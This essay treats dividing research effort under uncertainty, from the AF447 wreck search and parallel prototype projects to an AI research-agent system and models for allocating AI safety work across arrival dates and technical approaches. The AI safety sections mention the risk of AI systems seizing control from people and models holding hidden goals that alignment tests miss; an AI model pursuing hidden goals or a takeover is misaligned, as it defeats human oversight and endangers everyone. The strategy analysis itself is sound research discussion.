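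One of the failed searches was for signals from the locator beacons on the plane's two recorders. The analysts gave each beacon an 80% chance of surviving the crash and allowed for both breaking together. This gave the search a 77% chance of detecting a beacon if the plane was within range, so they cut the probability of each place it had covered to 23% of its earlier value.

The wreck was in one of those places. Investigators later recovered a beacon and found that it gave no signal even with a full battery. *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"* (2014) points out that anyone who had ruled out the area because it had already been searched would never have found the wreck.

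Suppose the area covered by the beacon search had started with a 60% chance of containing the wreck. Ruling the area out would have reduced that chance to zero, while using the 77% estimate would have reduced it to 26%. Stone and colleagues doubted the beacons enough to draw a second map that assumed both had failed, and the wreck lay in a high-probability part of that map. The 2011 search began near the center of the circle and found the wreck within a week. The analysts think planning the 2010 search this way could have saved up to a year.

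They also say that they should have estimated the beacons' condition and the wreck's location jointly instead of drawing two maps. If the beacons always survived or broke together, a search over the right place had a 28% chance of hearing nothing, made up of a 20% chance that the beacons were broken and an 8% chance that they worked but the sensors missed them. So if the wreck was there, the silence was probably due to broken beacons, and listening again would have been nearly useless.

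Research can fail in the same way. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the institute's laboratory test could not have recognized a working antiviral. After ten failed researcher-years, the probability that a virus is the cause is then 0.48 instead of 0.42. But the probability that both a virus is the cause and the test works is only 0.30, below the 0.38 probability of an immune cause. The next researcher should go to B if the antiviral team keeps its old test, and to A if it gets a new one.

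*On the true detection probability of the uniformly optimal search plan* (Hong, 2025) treats the chance of detection as an objective property of the sensor that physics or repeated trials can establish. This was too optimistic even for the beacons. For a new line of research, the return function usually depends on judgement as much as the target probability does.

### Testing the favorite twice

Should a second team repeat work on the leading hypothesis while other hypotheses are still untested? The forum post *Simultaneous Redundant Research* considers a big problem with many researchers, little time, and more teams than subproblems. It suggests that the spare teams run the same study as another team, using the same methods at the same time, so that a delay to one team doesn't delay the result.

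A reader objected that covering every subproblem first isn't always best. Suppose the leading hypothesis has a 50% probability of being right, and one experiment gives the wrong answer about it 10% of the time. The next experiment could either cut that error rate to 5% or be the first test of a long shot with a 1% probability. The reader would keep testing the leading hypothesis until its probability fell below 1%, and only then test long shots.

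The second experiment on the leading hypothesis is worth running before the long shot is tested. In 5% of cases where the leading hypothesis is true, the second experiment would detect this after the first had missed it. That adds 0.5 × 0.05, or 2.5 percentage points, to the chance of finding the truth, while testing the long shot adds 0.01 × 0.9, or 0.9 points. By the equal-marginal-value rule, the reader is wrong only about when to stop. If each further experiment halves the error rate, the third adds 1.25 points and the fourth adds 0.6, so the long shot should be tested after three experiments, when the leader still has a probability of 2.5%.

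The answer also depends on how likely the long shot is to be right. With these error rates, a first test of gene therapy, which has a 10% chance of being right, would add 9 points, while a second test of the virus hypothesis would add 3. Even the 1% hypothesis should come before a second test that is likely to repeat the first one's mistake. Copying another team's methods exactly protects against accidents and delays, but not against a flaw in the methods.

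### What a test that reveals the cause is worth

Now suppose a test could tell the institute the cause for certain. Under logarithmic returns its value has a simple formula. Without the test, the best the institute can do with a total effort of N is the proportional split, which has an expected value of ln N + Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ. With the test, all of N goes to the right approach and the value is ln N. The difference is

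H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

This is the loss from not knowing the cause, which was 0.90 for the institute. It is called the *entropy* of the probabilities, and it is zero when one approach is certain to be right and highest when all are equally likely. The test therefore helps as much as multiplying N by e^0.90, or about 2.5. If each doubling of effort adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a cure, the test adds about 13.

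A test that costs c researcher-years leaves N − c for the cure. Testing first is better if ln(N − c) is greater than ln N − H, which means

c < N × (1 − e^(−H))

The institute should therefore be willing to spend up to 59% of its whole program on finding the cause. The table shows similarly high figures when returns saturate.

| Total researcher-years | Chance of a cure without the test | Researcher-years needed for the same chance if the cause is known | Most the test is worth |
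|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23.6% | 2.7 | 2.3 (46%) |
| 10 | 38.5% | 4.9 | 5.1 (51%) |
| 40 | 79.3% | 15.7 | 24.3 (61%) |
| 100 | 97.2% | 35.7 | 64.3 (64%) |

For a very small program the share falls to 40%, which is Christiano's limit of 1.67 in another form.

Real tests usually leave the institute with some uncertainty. A test is worth the average amount by which it reduces the entropy. A test that shows only whether a virus is the cause is worth 0.67, equivalent to multiplying effort by 1.96. If it gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, its value falls by nearly half, to 0.36, equivalent to multiplying effort by 1.43.

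Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, found the same relationship in gambling. A gambler who bets at fair odds and receives advance signals about the results can grow their money exponentially, at a rate no higher than the rate at which the signals carry information.

Work on the approaches can continue while a test is run. Suppose the institute has ten people for ten years, and one of them needs the first two years to run a decisive test. The other nine can do 18 researcher-years of work in the meantime, and whichever approach is right will get 80 more afterwards. Under logarithmic returns, all 18 should go to A. The proportional split would be a mistake here, because B or C will get the later 80 if it turns out to be right. A funder who expects a clear answer soon can therefore concentrate on the favorite until it arrives.

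### At once or one after another

Often the only way to find out whether an approach works is to start on it. The prototypes in Nelson's fighter example test approaches this way. *Parallel Strategies in Development Projects* describes running such projects side by side only until a clear choice is possible.

In Scherer's account of Nelson's 1961 article, building and flying a prototype takes 20 months, finishing a good design takes another 20, and finishing a poor one another 50. Scherer objects that Nelson considered only prototypes built at the same time, and left out the option of building one, finishing it if it is good, and otherwise dropping it and building another. The table uses Nelson's costs and probabilities, and its last column adds the $1 million that Nelson assumed each month of delay would cost.

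| Plan | Expected cost | Expected months | Cost including delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90.0 million | 58.0 | $148.0 million |
| Two at once | $88.0 million | 50.8 | $138.8 million |
| Three at once | $90.8 million | 46.5 | $137.3 million |
| Up to three, one after another | $80.4 million | 65.7 | $146.1 million |

Building prototypes in turn is the slowest plan but also the cheapest, because 40% of the time the first design is good and nobody builds a second. A comparison of the last two rows shows that building three at once is the better plan if saving a month is worth more than about $0.54 million.

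Scherer prefers to measure the harm from delay by the benefits people go without in the meantime. The larger those benefits, the stronger the case for parallel work. An institute seeking a cure for a common and deadly illness should pursue its approaches side by side, even if most of the work turns out to be unnecessary, while one studying a mild illness can try them one at a time.

Plans that mix the two usually do better than either alone. In one of Scherer's calculations, each project has a 5% chance of success and the funder wants a 95% chance of at least one success within six periods. The cheapest schedule runs 6 projects in the first period, then 7, 8, 10, 12 and 17 in the next five. Starting small is cheaper because the funder can cancel the later projects after an early success. Moderate departures from this schedule add little to the cost, and in a related calculation the total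 number of projects mattered much more than their timing.

What the teams learn from each other can also determine whether they should work in turn or in parallel. Working in turn is favored if a finished project makes the next one more likely to succeed, and working in parallel is favored if teams help each other while their projects are still running.

### When failure may mean that the problem is hard

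So far, a failure has counted only against the approach that failed. Wu studies a solver who can't tell whether an approach is wrong or the problem is just hard. The solver has one unit of effort to divide among approaches at each moment, and can invent a new approach at a fixed cost. Each approach is either valid or flawed, independently of the others. Only work on a valid approach can succeed, and it does so at a steady rate that is higher if the problem is easy. The solver doesn't know how hard the problem is, but its difficulty is the same for every approach. Success is worth less the later it comes.

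If the solver knows the difficulty, the best policy is to work on one approach for a fixed time, then drop it for good, invent another and give that the same time. Failure on one approach is no evidence about the others, so a new approach always looks as promising as the last one did at the start, and it never becomes worth going back to an abandoned one. The fixed time is longer when new approaches take more work to invent, and shorter when valid ones succeed faster.

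When the problem's difficulty is unknown, the best policy does return to earlier approaches. In Wu's example, each approach has a 75% chance of being valid, and the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard. With time measured in years, a valid approach succeeds at a rate of 2 per year if the problem is easy and 1 per year if it is hard. The solver works on the first approach for 1.06 years, then on a second for the same length of time. If neither has succeeded, the solver splits effort between the two until year 2.25, and only then invents a third. The table shows what changes while the solver works on the second approach without success.

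| | Year 1.06 | Year 2.12 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the problem is hard | 60% | 69% |
| Probability that the first approach is valid | 41% | 43% |
| Expected success rate of more work on the first approach | 0.518 per year | 0.516 per year |
| Expected success rate of a new approach at the start | 1.05 per year | 0.98 per year |

The second failure makes it more likely that the problem is hard. That would partly explain the first failure, so the first approach is now more likely to be valid than when the solver left it. But it would also succeed more slowly if it is valid, and these two effects almost cancel out. The solver returns to the first approach mainly because a new one has become less attractive. A new approach's expected success rate has fallen by 7%, but inventing it takes as much effort as before.

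After inventing a new approach, the solver works only on that one until it has had as much work as the old ones. Then the solver works on all the approaches together, up to a higher total each time, before inventing another.

If hard problems can still be solved, the solver never stops inventing approaches, even if they would have refused to start on a problem they knew was hard. After a very long run of failures, the most likely explanation is that all the existing approaches are flawed. Work on flawed approaches gives no evidence about difficulty, so the solver's estimate of the difficulty returns to its starting point, and a new approach becomes worth trying again. If "hard" means impossible, the solver eventually stops inventing approaches and keeps working on the ones they have.

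The model leaves out much that matters in practice. In the model, all approaches look alike at the start, and the solver sees no sign that one is going well until it succeeds. When approaches do differ, Wu finds that the best policy is to equalize their current success rates rather than the hours spent on them, and that returning to old approaches can make sense even when the difficulty is known. The institute, for example, keeps working on antivirals after starting immune drugs because its remaining options are worse than A was, and it has no supply of new ones as good as A.

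Wu also considers an entrepreneur who bears the cost of new ideas but shares the reward with an investor. The entrepreneur then stays too long on each approach. A scientist may do the same if switching means spending months learning a new field and sharing the credit for any discovery. A research funder that paid for the learning time would address this problem directly.

### Software that changes its own split

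PrimeScientist, Yu and colleagues' system for dividing a token budget between research plans, uses a rule to change the split as the budget runs down. One AI agent writes plans, and another carries them out by coding and running experiments. When the system selects an untested plan, the second agent carries it out. When it selects a tested plan, the first agent reads the results and proposes up to three variations.

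The system selects a branch of plans with probability proportional to Q^α, where Q is the branch's average score so far. The exponent α is 1 divided by the fraction of the budget left, capped at 10. For an untested plan, the system combines its parent plan's score with the first agent's estimate of how promising the untested plan is.

| Budget left | α | Chance of choosing the better branch | Chance of choosing the other |
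|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 67% | 33% |
| 50% | 2 | 80% | 20% |
| 25% | 4 | 94% | 6% |
| 10% | 10 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

The institute's best plan is the opposite, starting with the favorite and spreading out later, because it gets different feedback. The institute learns only that it has not yet found a cure, which is evidence against whatever it has tried most. PrimeScientist gets a score for every attempt and keeps the best result. Its early attempts show which branches are good, and that knowledge is more useful while there is budget left to act on it.

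On 12 tasks that required rediscovering known findings about AI, PrimeScientist scored 0.774 on average, 10.3% higher than the simpler AutoResearch's 0.702. It did better on six tasks, equally well on two and worse on four. Without the task where it gained most, its lead shrinks to 3.7%. Each system made only one full search per task.

PrimeScientist made 50.6% fewer attempts, 13.3 per task instead of 27, but that doesn't mean it used half as many tokens, because both systems had the same limit of 1.5 million. In an analysis of token use on programming tasks, 38% went on planning. Making fewer attempts still saves computing time when each one involves training a model or running a long experiment, since the token limit doesn't count that time.

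Yu and colleagues also compared different rules for choosing plans while keeping the rest of the system the same. On eight tasks, their rule averaged 0.598. Always choosing the highest-scoring branch averaged 0.563, a standard rule that favors rarely tried branches averaged 0.551, and choosing at random averaged 0.546. Random choice scored more than 90% as high as their rule, so much of the system's performance must come from its other parts.

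Another comparison, on six tasks with a smaller model, tested the changing exponent against fixed values of α. The changing exponent averaged 0.537, against 0.507 with α fixed at 10, 0.502 at 0 and 0.452 at 3. If the gains came from the right balance between spreading out and concentrating, the middle value should not have done worse than both extremes. But chance could explain much of the pattern, because there were only two searches per task for each fixed exponent and three for the changing one.

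In the clearest comparison, which used three searches on each of six programming tasks, PrimeScientist and AutoResearch had almost identical average scores (0.4363 and 0.4359), but PrimeScientist made 24% fewer attempts. The reduction in attempts therefore looks more dependable than the improvement in quality.

Planning also has to improve results enough to justify the tokens it uses. On a task about speeding up a database, PrimeScientist scored 0.42 with 250,000 tokens, while AutoResearch scored 0.52. With a million tokens, PrimeScientist led 0.57 to 0.54. Neither system had a clear advantage at any budget on the other two tasks compared. A single round of planning can use 100,000 to 300,000 tokens, which could exhaust the smallest budget, so a system with so few tokens may do better to pick one line of work and start on it.

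## AI safety: dividing effort between early and late arrival of advanced AI

AI safety researchers don't know when advanced AI will arrive, and the best preparation depends on the date. The useful work is on today's systems and with today's companies if it arrives within a few years, but training students or building a theory may do more good if it arrives decades from now. The arrival date is therefore a target, like the cause of the institute's illness. Work aimed at early arrival has its full value only if advanced AI arrives early. But an early date leaves other people less time to work on the problem, so each extra researcher-year adds more.

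Suppose 100 people work steadily on AI safety. They will have done 500 researcher-years of work if AI arrives in five years, and 2,500 if it arrives in 25. Under logarithmic returns, one more researcher-year adds five times as much to the chance of success in the early case. Preparing for early arrival is then better if the probability of early arrival is above one in six.

### Two models from 2015

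*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) turns this argument into two models. In both, "early" means that roughly human-level AI arrives within 20 years, by 2035, and "later" means that it arrives in 20 to 70 years, by 2085. The models leave out the possibility that it arrives after 2085 or never.

The direct-value model compares a little extra work on each case:

value of early work / value of later work = (p_early / p_later) × (n_early / n_later) × (r_later / r_early)

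Here p is the probability of each case, n is the relevance of today's work to that case, and r is the total work that will have been done on the problem by the time AI arrives. Relevance should usually be higher for the early case, because people can better foresee what will be useful. With the median estimates, the ratio is 0.22 × 1.5 × 10, or 3.3 in favor of work on the early case.

That model assumes today's work has no effect on how much other people do later. The growth model assumes the opposite, that work attracts more work and the total grows exponentially until AI arrives. Raising today's total by 1% then raises the final total by 1%, whenever that is. Under logarithmic returns, a 1% increase adds the same amount to the chance of success at any date, so the time remaining drops out. What matters is how large a percentage one unit adds to h, the work done so far:

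value of early work / value of later work = (p_early / p_later) × (h_later / h_early)

Multiplying the medians gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so later work is about one and a half times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt intended the two models to err in opposite directions and expected the true value to lie between their results.

The estimates came from a few researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute, and only the probabilities followed a discussion.

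| Ratio | Estimates | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, early to later | 8 | 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| Relevance of today's work, early to later | 5 | 0.5 to 3 | 1.5 |
| Total work by arrival, later to early | 5 | 1.4 to 30 | 10 |
| Work done so far, later to early | 5 | 1 to 10 | 3 |

In the direct-value model, the lowest estimates of every factor give 0.12 and the highest give 153. The growth model's range is 0.17 to 17. Probably nobody held all the extreme views at once, but Cotton-Barratt warns that replacing one person's estimates with another's could turn a clear preference for early work into a clear preference for later work. The firmest conclusion was that neither kind of work is better by several orders of magnitude.

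With the other estimates held at their medians, early work is the better choice in the direct-value model if early arrival is more than 6% likely, and in the growth model if it is more than 25% likely. The models give different answers only between those two probabilities. The median estimate, odds of 0.22 or a probability of 18%, falls in that range, so the 2015 answer depended on the model.

It also depended on logarithmic returns, as Cotton-Barratt acknowledged. Under the square-root law, ten times as much total work lowers the marginal return by a factor of only 3.2, and the direct-value ratio falls from 3.3 to a nearly even 1.04. The growth ratio falls to 0.21, because under this law a 1% increase adds more when the total is large.

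Uncertainty about future effort complicates the third factor, because the marginal return depends on 1/r. Suppose r, the total effort on one problem, is equally likely to reach 10 or 1,000 researcher-years. The average of r is 505, but the average of 1/r is about 0.05, the same as if r were known to be about 20. A problem that might stay neglected therefore deserves more attention than its average total effort suggests.

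Cotton-Barratt also asked whether people would naturally do too little work aimed at early arrival. Someone could reasonably put a 1% chance on early arrival and spend 20 years preparing for it, yet look silly afterwards in most of the other 99% of cases. Cotton-Barratt thought the fear of looking silly would keep people away from such work more than the appeal of a close and concrete danger would attract them.

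### Christiano's tenfold guess

In 2016, Christiano guessed that an hour of alignment work is perhaps ten times as important if AI arrives within 15 years as if it arrives later. He based the guess on simple heuristics about diminishing returns and did not include the probability of early arrival. The guess therefore corresponds to relevance times total work in the direct-value model, a product that is 15 at the medians. With a factor of 10, work aimed at early arrival is better if early arrival is more than about 9% likely.

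Christiano used the guess to decide which kind of AI to study. He thought prosaic AI, meaning AI built without fundamentally new ideas, was much more likely if AI came soon. Suppose AI has a 10% chance of arriving early, and the chance that it is prosaic is 80% if it arrives early and 20% if it arrives late. The overall probability of prosaic AI is then 26%. If each hour of research counts ten times as much in the early case, prosaic AI accounts for 52% of the value at stake, so research on it deserves about twice the weight that its overall probability would suggest.

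### What the future is worth in each case

These comparisons treat preventing a catastrophe as equally valuable whenever AI arrives. The philosopher William MacAskill and Mia Taylor dropped that assumption in *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, a rough research note published by Forethought in January 2026. They compared three dates by which AI might be doing all the research that improves AI: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. Preventing an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from people, is worth more if people would then use their control well.

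Each author estimated the chances of avoiding four other failures over roughly the next century. Fewer than 20 people might gain control of nearly all resources. A war or pandemic might wreck civilization. People whose values are not good enough might gain power. People with good values might fail to reflect on them properly or to reach agreements with others. Multiplying the four chances gives the value of a future without a takeover, on a scale where 1 is close to the best possible.

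| Full automation of AI research by the end of | Taylor | MacAskill |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

Leaving aside how likely each date is, a person should prepare for advanced AI arriving in 2027 instead of 2035 only if they could reduce the risk of takeover by at least 29% more in the 2027 case, using Taylor's numbers, or 54% more, using MacAskill's. Their estimates of how good the future would be after 2027 differ almost fivefold, but only the ratios between dates affect the choice. Preparing for 2045 instead of 2035 would require a reduction 58% to 93% greater. The 93% figure looks too high, because Taylor's four printed chances for 2045 multiply to 0.16, not 0.14. Using 0.16 would lower the figure to about 75%.

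Forethought gives researchers and funders different advice. People who already know the field and can start at once should probably plan for earlier arrival dates, because skilled labor will be scarce if advanced AI comes soon. Funders should plan for a date closer to 2035, because billions of dollars are hard to spend well in a year or two, and a slower transition might let them pay for AI systems to do safety research on a large scale. Work to improve the future if there is no AI takeover, such as preventing coups, should plan for arrival around 2045, since an AI takeover is less likely by default on longer timelines.

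The authors say that a slightly different model, or estimates made on another day, could easily make the 2027 case look best. One reader objected that they hardly explain why they assume the United States would lose its lead in AI over time. They do give reasons, including that China may learn to make advanced chips and may expand industrial production faster. This assumption lowers the value of later dates more than any other, and without it both 2035 and 2045 would look better compared with 2027.

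Readers also disagreed about what the community neglects. One thought it gave medium and long timelines too little attention. A commenter on Ord's *broad timelines*, an essay that recommends planning for a wide range of dates, argued that most people should still focus on early arrival, partly because work aimed at early arrival stays useful if AI comes late, while long-term work helps less if AI comes early.

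This kind of reuse could reverse the growth model's answer. The model's ratio of 0.66 means that a unit of early-focused work is worth 34% less than a unit of later-focused work. If more than about a third of each unit of early-focused work also counts toward the later case, and nothing carries over in the other direction, early-focused work is better.

Ord's essay also defends slow projects. A book with a one in five chance of appearing too late keeps 80% of its expected value, and less competition could make up for the other 20%. The discount is right for the risk of lateness, but it leaves out any extra value that work would have if advanced AI arrives early.

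In his newsletter Multiplier, Trevor Levin combines both considerations in an example about whether to start a two-year master's degree in public policy in January 2027. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had roughly estimated what share of the important decisions about AI will fall in each period. Levin multiplied each share by how much difference one person's work might make in that period.

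| Period | Share of important decisions | Weight for one person's influence | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

In the example, the degree makes a person 40% more effective each year from 2029 to 2036, but they lose the years before 2029. On the unweighted shares, taking the degree scores 1.4 × 45, or 63, against 60 for starting work at once. On the weighted shares, it scores 61 against 87. Levin took the weights from a survey about a slightly different question and says they may be totally wrong. However, a weight of 1.2 on the period before 2029 would cancel the degree's advantage, so the case for starting at once doesn't depend on a difference nearly as large as the ninefold one between Levin's first and last periods.

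Delaney's *What timelines to act on* lists reasons to plan for early and for late arrival, and leans slightly toward early. Delaney suggests planning around the date by which there is a 30% chance that advanced AI will have arrived. This rule is simple to use, but Delaney admits that the right method in theory is to add up a plan's value over all possible dates, weighting each by its likelihood.

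### Putting current forecasts into the models

In 2015, Cotton-Barratt wrote that almost everyone considered late arrival much more likely. Forecasts have since moved much earlier. In *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander gives a 25% chance that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, a 50% chance by 2034 and a 75% chance by 2045. Even if all the remaining probability fell between 2034 and 2085, early and later arrival would be about equally likely under the 2015 definitions. With the other medians unchanged, the direct-value ratio rises to 15 and the growth ratio to 3, so both models now favor early work.

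The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects advanced AI much sooner. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in November that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed development. Once it arrived, a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

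The next table uses these numbers and assumes that AI will arrive by 2085 if it does not arrive early. The forecasts concern different levels of ability, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

| Forecast | Chance of early arrival | Direct-value ratio | Growth ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 median, early means by 2035 | 18% | 3.3 | 0.66 |
| Alexander, by 2034 | 50% | 15 | 3 |
| Alexander, by 2027 | 25% | 5 | 1 |
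| AI Futures Project, before 2028, low end | 35% | 8.1 | 1.6 |
| AI Futures Project, before 2028, high end | 65% | 28 | 5.6 |

The group has often changed its forecasts. At the end of 2025 it moved its dates later, putting superintelligence in 2034, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. By the time of AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the group's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, had moved the median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. The biggest reason for November's change was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

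Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence for that estimate, so few outsiders can check it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, though not far below. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that such forecasts rely too much on tests with clear right answers. Naam says that, according to data from inside OpenAI and Google, AI completes much shorter tasks in real work than the forecasts implied, and that the gap is growing.

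Recent experience is a reason not to discount the early dates too heavily, though. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that most had predicted slower progress than occurred. Forecasters with the best records in geopolitics underestimated progress the most, while the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it. A funder with no strong view could reasonably try both 25% and 50% as the probability that advanced AI arrives by the end of 2027.

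### When only a year is left

Ratios such as 8 and 28 are too high because they combine new probabilities with old estimates of all the other factors. In 2015, the early period had 20 years left. If "early" now means by the end of 2027, it has about one year left, and all the other factors have to change too.

The gap in total work is smaller when the dates are closer together. Forethought reports that the effective altruism community has grown by 10% to 25% a year. If total safety work grows by 20% a year, it will be 4.3 times as large at the end of 2035 as at the end of 2027, not ten times. At 10% a year the factor is 2.1, and at 25% it is 6. The factor could be higher if governments and companies join in later, or if AI systems do safety research.

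Relevance changes even more. Researchers understand the AI of 2027 better than that of 2035, but work they finish in 2029 is no use in 2027. Let q be the share of early-focused work begun today that people would complete and put into use in time. The direct-value ratio becomes

(p_early / p_later) × 1.5 × q × 4.3

The next table gives the value of q at which early and later work are equally good, assuming AI arrives either by the end of 2027 or around 2035. The last column adds MacAskill and Taylor's estimates that the future is worth 29% to 54% more in the 2035 case.

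| Chance of arrival by the end of 2027 | Share that must be ready in time | Same, allowing for the value of the future |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 47% | 60–72% |
| 35% | 29% | 37–44% |
| 50% | 16% | 20–24% |
| 65% | 8% | 11–13% |

Researchers inside an AI company who can improve the safety tests for the next model may have a q close to 1, so they should prepare for early arrival even if its probability is only 25%. A foundation that needs six months to choose grants for two-year projects has a q near zero, so it should prepare for later arrival even if the probability of early arrival is 65%. The researchers and the foundation can agree about when advanced AI will arrive and still be right to prepare for different arrival times. Forethought's advice to researchers and funders follows the same pattern, but its argument is about scarce talent and money that is hard to spend.

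The growth model also looks different now. In 2015, the median view was that the later case had received three times as much work as the early one. Levin suspects that the field's present effort is close to the weighted shares in the earlier table, with 44% going to the period before 2029. If past work were divided the same way, the later case would have received only 1.3 times as much as the early one. The growth ratio would then favor early work only if early arrival were more than 44% likely, so following it would again mean dividing effort in proportion to each case's probability.

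Growth also takes time. Forethought's examples of work that pays off slowly include reaching out to students and supporting candidates for junior political offices, who could later win more influential ones. If AI arrives in 2027, that work will achieve little, regardless of the growth model. Cotton-Barratt thought later-focused work was useful mainly for attracting more people and attention, and a short deadline makes recruitment even more clearly a way to prepare for later arrival.

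Some plans rely on AI systems to do much of the safety research after they have automated AI research but before they become far more capable than people. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that the new evidence makes both earlier automation and a rapid acceleration afterwards more likely. A faster acceleration would leave less time for AI systems to do this research, which raises the value of safety work people can finish beforehand and lowers the value of plans that need a long period with helpful AI.

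### When the early case is hopeless

The calculations so far assume that extra work is most valuable where the least total work will be done. In the box model, this is no longer true when the total is below the lowest plausible difficulty, because extra work then has no chance of success. If making superhuman AI safe needs at least ten more years of research, an extra researcher-year achieves nothing in the 2027 case, however neglected that case is, so direct safety work should aim at later arrival.

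Delaney calls this "playing to your outs", a card player's term for planning around the cards that could still win the game. Someone who is very pessimistic about early arrival should focus on later arrival, where success is still possible. Someone who thinks the overall risk is low may instead have reason to focus on early arrival, because most of the risk could come from it. For example, if AI has a 25% chance of arriving early, with a 40% risk of disaster if it does and a 5% risk if it comes later, early arrival accounts for 73% of the total risk.

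When early work seems hopeless, another option is to try to make AI arrive later. A commenter on *broad timelines* thinks people do too much alignment research compared with work on lengthening timelines, because alignment is less likely to succeed if time is short. Mowshowitz has seen no plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if somebody builds it in 2027, and concludes that people need more time. Lifland and colleagues also call for pausing development or slowing it substantially. Efforts to pause or slow development have to start before AI arrives, so they also count as work on the early case, and the models apply to them with a different q and chance of success.

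Because the forecasts move so often, it also matters how easily people can change plans. Delaney points out that people who prepare for early arrival still have time to switch if they are wrong, unlike people who prepare for 2045 and are surprised in 2027. But switching later doesn't suit work that has to happen in a fixed order over many years. Forethought gives the example of building up AI safety research in China, which will probably take a long time and matters most if AI comes late. If everybody puts that off until early arrival has failed to happen, hiring more people won't make up for the lost years.

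## AI safety: dividing effort between technical approaches

People who agree about when advanced AI will arrive can still disagree about what kind of AI it will be and what would make it safe. In 2016, Christiano argued that "prosaic" AI, built without new ideas about how intelligence works, should probably be the largest focus of alignment research, although he saw only a "reasonable chance" (more than 10%) that AGI would be built this way. He argued that someone in 1990 who had to write down a concrete way to build AGI could easily have assigned a 10% to 20% probability to the same cluster of methods.

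An approach with a target probability of 0.1 can deserve the most effort if progress on it is much faster than on anything else. Christiano thought that aligning prosaic AI was nearly as tractable in 2016 as it would be once such AI existed, because the existing proposals depended little on details like the architecture. The remaining probability covered designs that nobody could describe. Suppose that probability was 0.9, and general theory meant to cover those designs would progress a twentieth as fast as work on prosaic AI. The first-unit value of theory would be proportional to 0.9 × 0.05, or 0.045, compared with 0.1 for prosaic AI. If theory progressed a fifth as fast, its value would be 0.18 and it would be the better choice.

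Some researchers, especially at MIRI, objected that aligning prosaic AI was probably infeasible, and that people would first need to understand intelligence much more deeply. This objection is about the return function, so it could be right even if prosaic AI were certain to arrive. Christiano replied that it is hard to be confident that a problem has no solution, because that means ruling out every possible one. He added that strong evidence of infeasibility would itself be valuable, because it would show that researchers could not catch up after such AI arrived and that safety would therefore depend on developers coordinating.

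Suppose a skeptic thinks there is a 20% chance that prosaic AI can be aligned. Suppose also that a unit of alignment research is worth 10 points if it can be, and 3 points as a warning if it can't. The expected value of the research is then 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.4 points, more than double the 2 points it would be without the warning. But failed research is a useful warning only if it convinces people that alignment isn't feasible, and ten years without a solution may just mean that the problem is hard.

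By 2026, prosaic AI looks far more likely than 10%. Developers train the strongest systems to predict text and then improve them with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Christiano was only partly right about the method, because he expected it to be mainly reinforcement learning. However, even the Transformer, the architecture behind much of the recent gain in efficiency, required no new theory of intelligence. LeCun still thinks a few conceptual breakthroughs are missing. *AI in 2025 gestalt* warns that a switch to a different kind of system could make much Transformer-specific safety work irrelevant, though some methods are surprisingly robust.

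Whether such systems can be aligned is still an open question. According to *AI #194*, Christiano now sees a "material risk of AI takeover in the next 6-12 months". He chose a likely target, but nobody has shown that the research will succeed in time.

### Covering different assumptions

Christiano wanted one approach to get the most attention. A year later, Krakovna argued in *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research* (2017) that different teams should start from different assumptions, so that at least some of the assumptions would turn out to be right. One such assumption concerns how closely future AI will resemble current systems. Researchers who expect a close resemblance tend to run experiments on today's AI, while the others tend to work on theory. They also disagree about how abstract a solution should be, whether to define a concept such as harm directly or have AI learn it from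 data, and whether to build AI as a single agent or out of many separate parts.

Krakovna considered a line of research worthwhile if it helped cover the reasonable assumptions. MIRI's work was controversial, but it combined assumptions that no other group was exploring, so Krakovna thought it quite useful. The neglected assumptions on Krakovna's list included AI made of separate modules and less popular learning algorithms.

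Even two options for each of these four questions make 16 combinations, and deciding to cover them all doesn't determine how many people each should get. Suppose one combination has a 30% chance of being right and 200 researchers, while another has a 1% chance and two researchers. If returns are logarithmic, the value of adding a researcher is proportional to the combination's chance of being right divided by the number of researchers it already has. That is 0.3/200, or 0.0015, for the popular combination and 0.01/2, or 0.005, for the neglected one. If the neglected combination's chance is only 0.1%, its value falls to 0.0005, and the next researcher adds more to the popular one. Both 1% and 0.1% might sound reasonable to someone listing assumptions, so a funder has to estimate the chances numerically.

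Krakovna also mentioned the idea of filtering grant proposals for quality and then choosing by lottery among those that pass. This would spread money without requiring anyone to rank good proposals, which makes sense if the ranking would be mostly noise.

Recent portfolios are also broad. *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*, from Anthropic's Alignment Science team, is a "tasting menu" of open problems. It includes the concern that tests of alignment mostly measure surface behavior, such as refusing harmful requests, instead of whether a model has hidden goals. The UK's Alignment Project is similarly broad. A list of problems helps a researcher find one to work on, but a funder applying the equal-marginal-value rule also needs to know how much effort each problem already gets.

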